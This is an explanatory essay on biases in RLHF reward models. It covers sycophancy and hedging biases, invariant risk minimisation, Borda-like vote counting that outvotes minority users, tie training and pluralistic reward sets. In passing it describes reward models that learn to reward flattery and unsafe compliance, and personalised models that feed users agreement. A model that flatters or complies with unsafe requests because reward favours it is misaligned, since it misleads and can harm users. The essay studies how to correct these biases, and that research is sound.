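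The five reward models in *One Bias After Another* preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, which express uncertainty, and hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Removing a single direction from their activations reduced this bias. The models then preferred hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and direct answers on questions they had got right. Distrusting features that are easy to learn would probably help these models, because they had learned the wrong preference. But it would also erase the preference for honest hedging from a model that had learned it correctly. Hedging words are easy to recognise, but judging whether they are appropriate requires knowing how likely the answer is to be right.

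A sycophantic opening such as "Yes, you are right", by contrast, is simple, but telling flattery from justified agreement requires knowing the right answer. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the five models preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also suppresses helpful agreement, as in the earlier BigBench test, so *One Bias After Another* classes sycophancy as a complex bias. Reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, and the paper classes this bias as complex too. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size for individual language models.

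A small expert is therefore unlikely to remove these biases, and it may increase their influence by removing the simple values that compete with them. Suppose the complex feature in the earlier example is sycophancy that the reward model has wrongly learned to reward. If the expert absorbs the simple feature, a predicted 73% preference for the valued answer becomes a 73% preference for the sycophantic one.

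A weak model could still help developers find features that may need correction. They could look at which features the model has learned, then ask people to compare answers that differ in one of them before deciding whether to remove that feature.

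## Preferences that hold in one community and reverse in another

Cross-source invariance treats a feature as suspect if it predicts people's choices differently across datasets or communities, regardless of how simple the feature is. This works well if people everywhere want the same things and only the biases differ, but in real preference data, what people want differs too.

### What seven datasets can measure

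Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for these differences without deciding in advance which features to examine. They analysed seven datasets:

- LMArena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers
- Reddit, where upvotes on comments stand in for preferences
- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic conversations that appear in many of the experiments above
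- PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contentious topics such as abortion
- Community Alignment, which also covers values
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety
- the preference data behind Tulu 3, an open language model

They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the results mostly concern matters on which people can reasonably differ. The method has four steps:

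1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's represents how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns 32 features for each dataset. About four are active in a typical pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the two don't correlate significantly.
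4. A regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

The first three steps find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ. Expressed preferences are the features that predict people's choices. A dataset in which every answer is formal can't show whether people like informality.

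PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction but different kinds of answers. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, which differed mainly in content. A preference can therefore seem to exist in only one community because only one dataset let people express it.

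Across five of the datasets, the features captured an average of 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward models 0.766, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The features captured 93% of the improvement for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so they miss much of what mattered to people in HH-RLHF.

The features seem to reflect people's reasons. Some Community Alignment participants explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues caution that the features predict choices but may not cause them.

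### Preferences that change sign

Because each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues needed another way to compare datasets. They chose 12 general features and had a language model judge which answer showed more of each, in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Some preferences were widespread, such as those for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Others reversed:

| Feature | Favoured in | Disfavoured in |
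|---|---|---|
| Informality and jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF | LMArena |

The reversals vary a lot in size. Slang raised an answer's win rate by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points on LMArena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. The refusal row comes from the separate analyses of each dataset.

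These datasets also differ in the kind of text people were judging. People on Reddit wrote their jokes for other readers, whereas the jokes in HH-RLHF come from a language model that someone asked for help. The same person could enjoy one kind and dislike the other. The comparison shows that the datasets reward opposite things, which is what matters to a developer who mixes them, but it doesn't prove that the communities have opposite tastes.

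### How invariant risk minimisation works

The best-known method for removing whatever varies between datasets is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their example, cows stand in green pastures in 80% of one country's photos and 90% of another's. A classifier trained on all the photos learns to rely partly on the grass, so it fails to recognise a cow on a beach. IRM aims to make the classifier rely on the cow's shape instead, because the link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries.

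IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input for which the same classifier w is the best possible one in every source:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every source e.

R_e is the average loss in source e. A representation that includes the grass fails the condition, because the best weight on grass differs between the two countries. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

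minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

Φ is the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some source, the slope there isn't zero and the penalty applies. A larger λ puts more weight on invariance and less on predicting well.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on coloured images of handwritten digits. The colour agreed with the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training sources, but in only 10% of the test images. A model trained the ordinary way classified 17% of the test images correctly, and one trained with IRM classified 67% correctly. The best possible score from shape alone was 75%, because the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels.

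The theory allows nearly everything to change between sources except how the label depends, on average, on its direct causes. That is reasonable for labeling animals, since what makes something a cow is the same everywhere. In preference data, however, the label is somebody's choice. If people choose an answer because it is informal, informality is a direct cause of the label, and two communities with opposite tastes violate the assumption. The penalty doesn't distinguish their disagreement from a change in the background behind an animal.

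Arjovsky and colleagues expect the link between an input and its human-annotated label to be stable if the annotation process is close to deterministic and "shared across environments". Communities with different tastes don't share an annotation process, so this expectation doesn't apply to them.

### Two sources that disagree about informality

A small example shows what invariance protects and removes. Suppose two communities compare pairs of answers. In every pair, one answer is more accurate and one is more informal, and in half the pairs the same answer is both. Both communities give accuracy a weight of +1, but the larger gives informality +2 and the smaller gives it −2.

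In the larger community, an answer that is both more accurate and more informal wins with probability σ(1 + 2), or 95%. One that is more informal but less accurate wins with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. Always picking the more informal answer is therefore right 84% of the time, and no other rule does better. In the smaller community, always picking the more formal answer is right equally often.

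An invariant model can use only accuracy. Raters prefer the more accurate answer 95% of the time when it also has the style their community likes, and 27% of the time when it doesn't, so the model predicts their choice correctly in 61% of pairs. A model trained on pooled data, with 80% of the pairs from the larger community, learns a weight of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.94 for informality, so it always ranks the informal answer higher.

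| Model | Larger community | Smaller community | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the source | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Pooled | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| Invariant | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Invariance is much better for the smaller community than pooling. A policy trained on the pooled scores with β = 0.1 would almost always choose an informal answer over an equally accurate formal one, although people in the smaller community would prefer the formal one 88% of the time. Training on the invariant scores leaves the policy as informal as it was before training. But both communities have strong preferences about formality, and the invariant scores erase the smaller community's preference for formal answers along with the larger community's preference for informal ones.

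The benefit also depends on the imbalance between the two communities' data. If the larger community supplied less than about two thirds of the pairs, the pooled model would rank answers by accuracy whenever the two features conflicted, and would pick the same answers as the invariant model. A developer could therefore get the same protection without an invariance penalty by balancing the two sources.

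Whether invariance overcorrects also depends on the relative sizes of the communities. With an 80 to 20 split, informality is worth 1.2 points to the average user, so removing it lowers the average true reward. With an even split, its average value is zero and it counts as spurious, even though everyone cares about it.

In this example, accuracy alone predicts choices the same way in both sources because the two tastes are equally strong. If the smaller community gave informality a weight of −1 instead of −2, the more accurate answer would win 61% of the time in one source and 69% in the other. The only exactly invariant prediction would then be a 50% chance for each answer, so strict invariance would remove accuracy even though both communities value it equally.

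The tastes in the example are also much stronger than most real ones. Informality changes an answer's win rate by 68 points in the example, compared with 7 points for slang on Reddit. A correction does less harm when it removes a milder reversal, though some real effects are large, such as the 31-point dislike of refusals on LMArena.

### When invariance misses its own target

IRM often fails to find the invariant prediction even when one exists, though the example so far has assumed that it succeeds. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied classification with some stable features and some that vary between sources. They proved that when the features combine linearly, IRM needs more sources than varying features to find the invariant prediction. Otherwise, its best solution relies on some of the varying features and fits the training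 data better than the invariant prediction does.

Preference data may well fail to meet this requirement. Five datasets would be enough for at most four varying features, but Movva and colleagues found that many of their 12 general features varied significantly across five datasets. The theorem assumes normally distributed features and unlimited data, so it is only a rough guide to reward models.

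The nonlinear result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the practical penalty and behaves like the invariant predictor on almost all the training data. On data from a source sufficiently unlike the training sources, it behaves like an ordinary model trained on pooled data, and it gets almost everything wrong if the varying features reverse there. A reward model could therefore pass an invariance check on the communities in its training data and still reward their preferred style in a new community that dislikes it.

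Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure with only two features. A stable one agreed with the label 90% of the time. A varying one agreed 80% of the time in one training source and 75% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test source. They compared the squared-error loss in the test source, where always predicting zero would give 0.50:

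| Method | Loss in the test source |
|---|---|
| Exact invariance | 0.18 |
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM with a very large penalty | 0.38 |

The practical version of IRM relied on the varying feature more than ordinary training did. This can happen because the penalty checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, and a prediction can pass that check in every source while still using the varying feature. Adding more training sources of the same kind didn't fix this. However, when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of the problem, IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

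They also showed that IRM is fragile when data are limited. When the error rates in three sources changed by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might cause, the strict version of the practical method could only predict zero. The same problem arose with the two communities with unequal tastes. A softer penalty avoids it, but someone must then choose how much variation to tolerate.

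Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted misleading cues in three text-classification datasets, in three ways each. When the cues reversed in the test data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. When the cues stayed as they were in training, IRM did worse than ordinary training by 2 to 12 points.

The researchers had planted those cues, so losing them removed nothing of value. Another of their tests used a cue closer to a partly genuine feature. They added the name Morgan Freeman mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly to negative ones. Actors' names can carry real information about a film, and the language model may have learned such associations before the experiment.

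A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 67% on reviews with a misleading name, but lowered it from 76% to 72% on the original reviews without added names. A penalty one tenth as strong raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that penalties on meaningful features need careful calibration. They trained only a single layer on top of a small language model, so a full reward model might behave differently.

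They also cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM helped little when the sources were natural genres of text and more when researchers had built the sources around a known bias. Preference datasets are natural sources. To build better ones, a developer would have to know the bias already, so the method would no longer be generic.

### Two reward-learning methods that use invariance

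*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* applies invariance to the policy and leaves the reward model unchanged. It infers two groups, as described earlier, and trains the policy to maximise

average reward − weight × variance of the groups' average rewards.

The method also lets the policy move further from the starting model on the group that is harder to improve. This could help with difficult prompts, but the groups needn't correspond to communities, and the rewards still come from one reward model. Suppose that model has learned the larger community's preference for informal answers. Those answers then score well on everyone's prompts, including prompts from people who dislike informality. The two communities appear equally satisfied, so the variance term has no difference in reward to reduce.

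The method of Ye and colleagues, PRISM, has no connection with the PRISM conversations. It doesn't compare sources either. It uses "group" in the mathematical sense, for a set of transformations that should leave the score unchanged, such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone. Besides the correlation penalty described earlier, it measures how similar the two answers in a pair are in each listed shortcut. It combines these into a similarity K between 0 and 1, which changes the loss to

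−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λK).

If two answers have the same length and tone, K is high, and the chosen answer needs a larger lead in score to reach the same loss. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs where the shortcuts can't explain the choice. If tone is listed as a shortcut, the method works against both Reddit's preference for informality and the opposite preference, and would do so even if every community agreed on tone.

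Both methods are mainly claimed to improve generalisation. The reported gains from group-invariant learning are more stable training and better results for a general assistant and for summarisation, while the reported gain from PRISM is higher accuracy on preference data unlike its training data. Preserving a community's own tastes isn't a listed contribution of either method. Better average results on new data wouldn't show that those tastes survive, since a method can improve the average by dropping a taste that doesn't help on those data.

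### Reversals that a developer should remove

There is still a good case for invariance, because developers often don't know who will use a model. In the two-community example, the invariant model is right 61% of the time in either community, while the pooled model could be right only 16% of the time. If avoiding the worst outcome matters most, it is reasonable to give up some accuracy in the larger community.

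Some of what varies between sources is also plainly bias, such as a link between gender and profession that no legitimate preference depends on. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of two professions a short biography described. The person's gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed the pattern. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%.

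The refusals on LMArena look like a similar case. Movva and colleagues found a feature that is strong when one answer refuses a request and the other contains unsafe material. LMArena users nearly always chose the unsafe answer. The researchers flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no significant loss on other abilities such as maths and following instructions.

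This is strong evidence that some local preferences shouldn't reach a general-purpose reward model, but weaker evidence for invariance. The researchers reversed the preference, rather than neutralising it, after deciding that one side was right. If it worked as intended, an invariant model trained on LMArena and HH-RLHF together would discard both the dislike of refusals and the preference for them. A model that neither rewards nor penalises refusals would probably score close to guessing on the safety questions, which is better than 8.9% but well short of 46.2%.

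### What separates a taste from a mistake

An invariance penalty treats a taste for jokes and a taste for unsafe answers the same way, because each predicts choices in one direction in some sources and in the opposite direction in others. The size of the effect doesn't distinguish harmless preferences from unsafe ones either. Few people would call a preference against mentions of environmental sustainability unsafe, yet in Community Alignment such mentions lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, slightly more than refusing did on LMArena.

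Some of the difference has factual causes that developers can investigate. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the sustainability result. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. For example, someone who asked what to wear to a formal event got advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Annotators seem to have disliked the irrelevance.

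In that case, the right correction is to stop the reward model from penalizing sustainability where it is relevant, perhaps by adding preference pairs in which it is relevant. Deleting the feature would prevent the model from learning that some users ask about sustainability.

Developers can check directly for a difference in taste by having both communities judge the same pairs of responses. If Reddit users and PRISM participants still disagree about the same joke in reply to the same question, neither the prompts nor the quality of the jokes can explain the disagreement. Developers can also give people more time or better information, which would expose choices based on a mistake.

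These checks won't settle the question of refusals. Many people who chose an explicit story over a refusal would probably choose it again after careful thought. The best reason to override some of these choices is that they can affect others. Instructions for a crime, for example, can hurt somebody who never took part in the comparison. Preference labels don't record that harm, so no statistical test on them can reveal it, and deciding that it outweighs the user's wishes is a value judgement.

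Even then, it is hard to decide which requests are unsafe. The refused requests that Movva and colleagues list as unsafe include one for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. Some people would call that harmful and others dark comedy. The decision affects model rankings as well as training. When the researchers recalculated the LMArena rankings with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 language models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

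A developer who decides feature by feature can override the preference for unsafe answers and still let informality vary between communities. The reward model then needs information about which community a user belongs to, and even that won't be enough when people within one community disagree.

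## Users outvoted in pooled comparisons

A developer who combines everyone's choices in one reward model can lose a minority's preferences even without applying any correction. *Distributional Preference Learning* illustrates this with an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who rely on the information to see how they could afford college.

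A student's income is hidden context because it affects the choice but is not included in the reward model's input. Hidden context also includes the instructions a labeler was following and momentary errors of judgement.

Suppose 80% of students value an answer about the grant at 0 and an alternative at 1, while the other 20% value them at 10 and 0. The grant answer has the higher average value, 2.0 against 0.8. But if all students choose the answer they value more, the grant answer loses 80% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, below the alternative. With β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer would mention the grant about once in a million times.

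Real choices are noisier, and the noise carries some information about how strong the preferences are. If each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the richer students pick the alternative only 73% of the time, while the low-income students pick the grant answer almost always. The grant answer still loses, with 41.5% of the votes. It needs low-income students to make up at least 32% of customers to win a majority, but only more than 9% to have the higher average value. Raising its value to them from 10 to 100 wouldn't help, because they already choose it nearly every time.

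### Why Bradley-Terry training counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others in the set. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution and doesn't affect the ranking.

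*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that answers with higher scores also have higher Borda counts. At the lowest loss, changing one answer's score can't improve the fit, so the average win rate the model predicts for that answer must equal its actual average win rate. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, an answer with a higher score must also have a higher actual win rate, which is what the Borda count measures.

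The strength of a preference therefore matters only if it changes how often an answer wins. When people always choose the answer they value more, the Borda count depends only on how each person ranks the answers, so a person's favourite counts the same whether they prefer it slightly or strongly to their second choice.

Comparing more answers can still reveal some strength of preference. Suppose the students compare eleven answers. The richer students rank the alternative just above the grant answer, while the low-income students rank the grant answer first and the alternative last. The grant answer's win rate is then 10 points lower than the alternative's among the richer students and 100 points higher among the low-income students. Overall it is 12 points higher, so Bradley-Terry training would now favour the grant answer.

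This makes the result depend on which other answers are in the data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. The example is a close case, since those two answers split their direct comparisons almost equally, but more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the effect.

The researchers found a similar effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each political group ranked it only second or third. A different option came first when the researchers changed how often each option appeared in comparisons. They had to estimate the strength of each group's preferences from a model of how people choose, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

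The Borda count also favours compromises. In the earlier example of three types of reader, the long and short summaries each had an average value of 1.33. A medium summary worth 1 to everyone has a lower average but the highest Borda count. The effect is tiny if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the medium summary beats the long one only 50.3% of the time. If readers always choose the summary they value more, the medium summary wins two thirds of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that critics think the Borda count rewards blandness. But a developer who wants every reader to get something of value might reasonably choose the medium summary.

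Another voting rule wouldn't necessarily help the low-income students. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to do well in comparisons with any rival policy, instead of scoring each answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average value when each person provides one comparison. But it would still always give the alternative if the only other choice were the grant answer.

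Real reward models also violate the theorem's last assumption, because all their scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with a limited set of features can misrank two answers even when every annotator agrees which is better. This can happen because the model has to fit all comparisons at once, and other comparisons can affect the total loss more. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

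### What debiasing adds to the loss

Pooled choices can still preserve part of a minority's preference if the prompts reveal something about the users. Suppose half of the low-income students mention money worries in their questions, and nobody else does. The grant answer always wins on those questions, but only 11% of the time on the rest. A reward model that takes the prompt as input can learn to favor the grant answer when the prompt mentions money worries.

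| Reward model | Low-income students told about the grant | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each student's income | All | 2.8 |
| Ranks by average value without knowing incomes | All | 2.0 |
| Pooled, uses mentions of money | Half | 1.8 |
| Pooled, ignores mentions of money | None | 0.8 |

Pooling alone fails the low-income students who didn't mention money. A debiasing rule that removes the exception also fails those who did, and lowers the average value from 1.8 to 0.8. A preference for simple reward functions could remove the exception because it adds complexity, and an information bottleneck could remove it because it is rare.

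The danger comes partly from pooling the labels. Without a record of who made each choice, the data look the same when a fifth of students want to hear about the grant as when none do and a fifth of the pairs are mislabelled. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting patterns with little support in the data, exists largely to stop it from learning such errors.

Whether debiasing would remove this exception depends on how common the topic is. Learning the exception lowers the average loss on college questions by 0.19, which is a lot. But if those questions make up one prompt in a thousand, the loss on the whole dataset falls by only about 0.0002, and even a light penalty could outweigh that.

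Debiasing can also help an outvoted minority. Suppose a rule discards everything the model learned about the grant, including the majority's dislike of it. A policy that initially gave each answer half the time would keep doing so, for an average value of 1.4. This is worse than keeping the exception but better than never mentioning the grant.

Majority voting can weaken the minority's preference before training begins, as it did with the taste for longer answers. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects use majority voting and treat disagreement as noise. If three students judged each pair and the majority decided, the grant answer would win 10% of the comparisons instead of 20%.

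### Training on pairs of equally good answers

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose a correction that doesn't require a list of biases. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways, and choose the winner of each pair at random. They analyse DPO and prove, for a simplified model, that ordinary training generally gives weight to spurious features even with unlimited data.

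Suppose a reward model scores a cheerful answer two points above an equally good plain one, and the pair is labelled at random. If the label favours the cheerful answer, training increases the lead with a force of only 0.12, because the model already gave that result a probability of about 0.88. If it favours the plain answer, training reduces the lead with a force of 0.88. Over many such ties, the lead shrinks towards zero and stays there. Because the tied answers are equally accurate and useful, this training doesn't weaken the reward for those qualities.

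The same thing happens to any feature that differs between tied answers, even if nobody has noticed it. Tie training could separate padding from thoroughness if people judge padded and unpadded versions of the same answer to be equally good. It also avoids the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw when they trained against lists and flattery, because its pressure on a feature stops at zero.

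Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose between two hotels. A hotel's quality depended on features such as price, distance and rating. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size, were correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers removed or reversed that correlation in the test data.

| Training | Link unchanged | Link removed | Link reversed |
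|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties in this test had large differences in the irrelevant details. Ties with smaller differences raised accuracy in the last column to 77%, according to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the same research.

### When a tie is really a disagreement

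The theory assumes that changing a spurious feature never changes anyone's preference. This assumption fails if half the users want formal answers, half want informal ones, and a developer records the even split as a tie.

This tie does no harm to a reward model that treats all prompts and users alike, because an even split already gives the two styles equal scores. But users who write informally may be more likely to want informal replies, and an ordinary model could learn that from the prompts. Ties made from those prompts would train it to ignore style. The random labels also replace people's real choices, so a developer can't later use them to learn each user's taste.

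A preference held by a slight majority would also shrink. If users favour detail by 60 to 40, detail has a lead of 0.41 points. If a developer then replaces the labels on a random 30% of the pairs with coin flips, the lead falls to 0.28 points.

Split votes are poor evidence that two answers are equally good. Four indifferent people judging a pair will split two against two 37.5% of the time, and so will four people drawn from an evenly divided population. Four people would split this way 15% of the time even when comparing the grant answer with its alternative. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences, although two per person can under mild conditions.

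Both tie-training papers constructed their ties instead of taking them from split votes. In the hotel test, Moya and colleagues calculated each hotel's quality from a formula and paired hotels with nearly equal results. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) changed features of a preferred answer that they knew were irrelevant, replacing a hotel's irrelevant details in one task and removing all the emojis from a safe reply in another. These ties are reliable because the researchers decided in advance what mattered, but for the same reason the experiments don't show what would happen with real disagreement.

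The blog post suggests two ways to collect ties. One is to let human or AI annotators say that two answers are about equally good. This could help the low-income students, provided the developer records each person's judgement separately. For example, the richer students might consider a one-point difference too small to matter and call the pair a tie, while the low-income students still choose the grant answer.

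| How the developer records the pair | Labels favouring the grant answer | Its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 20% | −1.39 |
| Anyone can declare a tie, which gets a random label | 60% | +0.41 |
| The majority's verdict of a tie applies to everyone | 50% | 0 |

When people can declare a tie, those with weak preferences can stop voting, so the comparisons give the reward model some information about preference strength. Letting the majority declare a tie for everyone discards this information.

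The other suggestion is to have a language model change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then have annotators check the result. If the rewrite drops a sentence about the Pell Grant, a panel of mostly richer students might say the quality hasn't changed. Tie training would then teach the reward model that the sentence is worthless.

*Selective Tie Learning* makes it more important to get the ties right. Its simplest method chooses the ties on which the current model has the strongest preference, because a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. When the link was reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy in the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. But if some of the ties are mistaken, the method will tend to choose those that contradict the model's strongest preferences,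 including any that are real. The paper leaves open how to build reliable ties.

### Several reward functions instead of one

Other methods are designed to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher should match the share of people who prefer it. In the grant example, the functions that score the grant answer higher should have a total weight of 20%.

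They build the set one reward model at a time, training each new model on the disagreement the earlier ones don't explain. In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four models matched people's votes better than any single model that always sides with one answer could. This comparison slightly favors the set, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict an 80 to 20 split. The advantage of a set is that each model in it can train a policy with a consistent point of view.

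The method doesn't need to know who made each choice, but it needs several labels for the same pair. The datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 labels per pair, and the labels in the dataset that averaged 10 came from reward models instead of people. Each extra function requires another training run and another policy to store.

Because the labels are anonymous, many different sets of functions can fit the same votes. One function might combine the low-income students' interest in grants with another group's taste in jokes, so no actual user would agree with it. A set that fits the overall votes therefore may not represent any real minority.

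The benefit also depends on how developers use the policies. If they choose one at random according to its weight, low-income students will hear about the grant only 20% of the time, and the average value will be 1.04. Letting students choose could raise the average to 2.8. The assistant could also present several answers or combine them.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions from the set without making it much worse at matching people's votes. They measure how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with a random person across all questions. If a fifth of the population disagrees with the rest on every question, a function that represents this group disagrees with a random person 80% of the time, four times the lowest possible rate. A cutoff at three times the lowest rate would remove it. A function that represents a group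 that differs from everyone else only about college grants would be kept.

### Learning how much each user values a feature

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, explain why choosing answers at random isn't enough. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the first leaves 49% unhappy every time. Choosing in proportion to the votes leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Their solution is to give each user a separate reward:

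reward for user h = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

Each φ is a feature of the prompt and answer that the model learns from all the raters' choices. Each weight w shows how much this user likes or dislikes the feature. When a new user arrives, the features stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights, which takes about 10 to 30 comparisons.

The researchers tested this with 500 simulated users who hadn't contributed to training. Each user liked or disliked 13 features, such as the length of an answer or its number of adverbs. With ten comparisons per user, the model predicted their choices about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading language models in 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons.

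Another result suggests that pooling can do damage that is hard to undo. The researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained without data on who made each choice, and adjusted only its last layer for each new user. This worked no better than leaving the model unadjusted, apparently because it hadn't learned features that could represent the differences between users.

Real users may be harder to predict than people with fixed opinions about 13 features. In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for users. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the researchers had removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, where personalisation helps little.

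The training data must record which rater made each choice, and it needs many raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on the error that shrinks to zero only as the number of raters grows, not as each rater provides more labels. If 1% of users care about a certain quality, a sample of 100 raters will include one of them on average, however many comparisons each person makes. A model that never learns to recognise the quality can't give it any weight for a new user.

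### Estimating the average from mixed users

A developer who wants a single policy for everyone needs only the average of users' rewards. But Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average value using anonymous comparisons. They propose a correction to DPO that uses pairs of comparisons labelled by the same user to estimate how much users' preferences vary, then adjusts the predicted win rate accordingly.

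The correction assumes fairly mild disagreement. In the grant example, users' preferences vary so much that the adjusted win rate would be −16%, which is impossible. The method includes a safeguard against negative values, but that wouldn't make the estimate accurate.

Another of their methods does recover the average if every type of user judges each pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose five students, one of them from a low-income family, judge the grant answer and its alternative, and all follow the Bradley-Terry model. They agree only about once in 190 times, when the four richer students go against their own mild preference. When they agree, they choose the grant answer more than 99% of the time, because the low-income student almost never chooses the alternative. These cases correctly show which answer has the higher average value, but the method discards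 the other 189 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can use them and still be guaranteed to reach the right policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type of user, which takes more training and storage.

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a simpler change. Standard training gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. The new method focuses on which answer people prefer instead of fitting the exact strength of the preference, and it works with existing reward models. The paper proves that this recovers the direction of the population's average preference under certain conditions. On real feedback and simulated populations, the method predicted preferences better than standard training and several methods that model user groups.

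Those conditions can't cover the grant example. An 80 to 20 vote could also come from a population in which everyone cares equally strongly, and the alternative would then have the higher average value. An estimator given the same votes in both cases returns the same answer, so it can't be right in both.

### Preferences that should stay outvoted

Giving strong preferences more influence isn't always an improvement. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Someone who badly wants help with a crime may value an answer at 10 just as sincerely as a student who wants information about a grant. If users report the strength of their own preferences, they have a reason to exaggerate. Borda voting doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because people can gain by misstating their rankings.

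Personalisation can also reinforce what users already believe. If someone repeatedly chooses answers that agree with them, a reward-feature model may give agreement a large weight after only a few dozen comparisons. The user then gets more flattery and fewer corrections. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps its sets small, partly to avoid creating echo chambers. It recommends that a model sometimes answer highly contested questions neutrally or refuse to answer, instead of reflecting the population's views.

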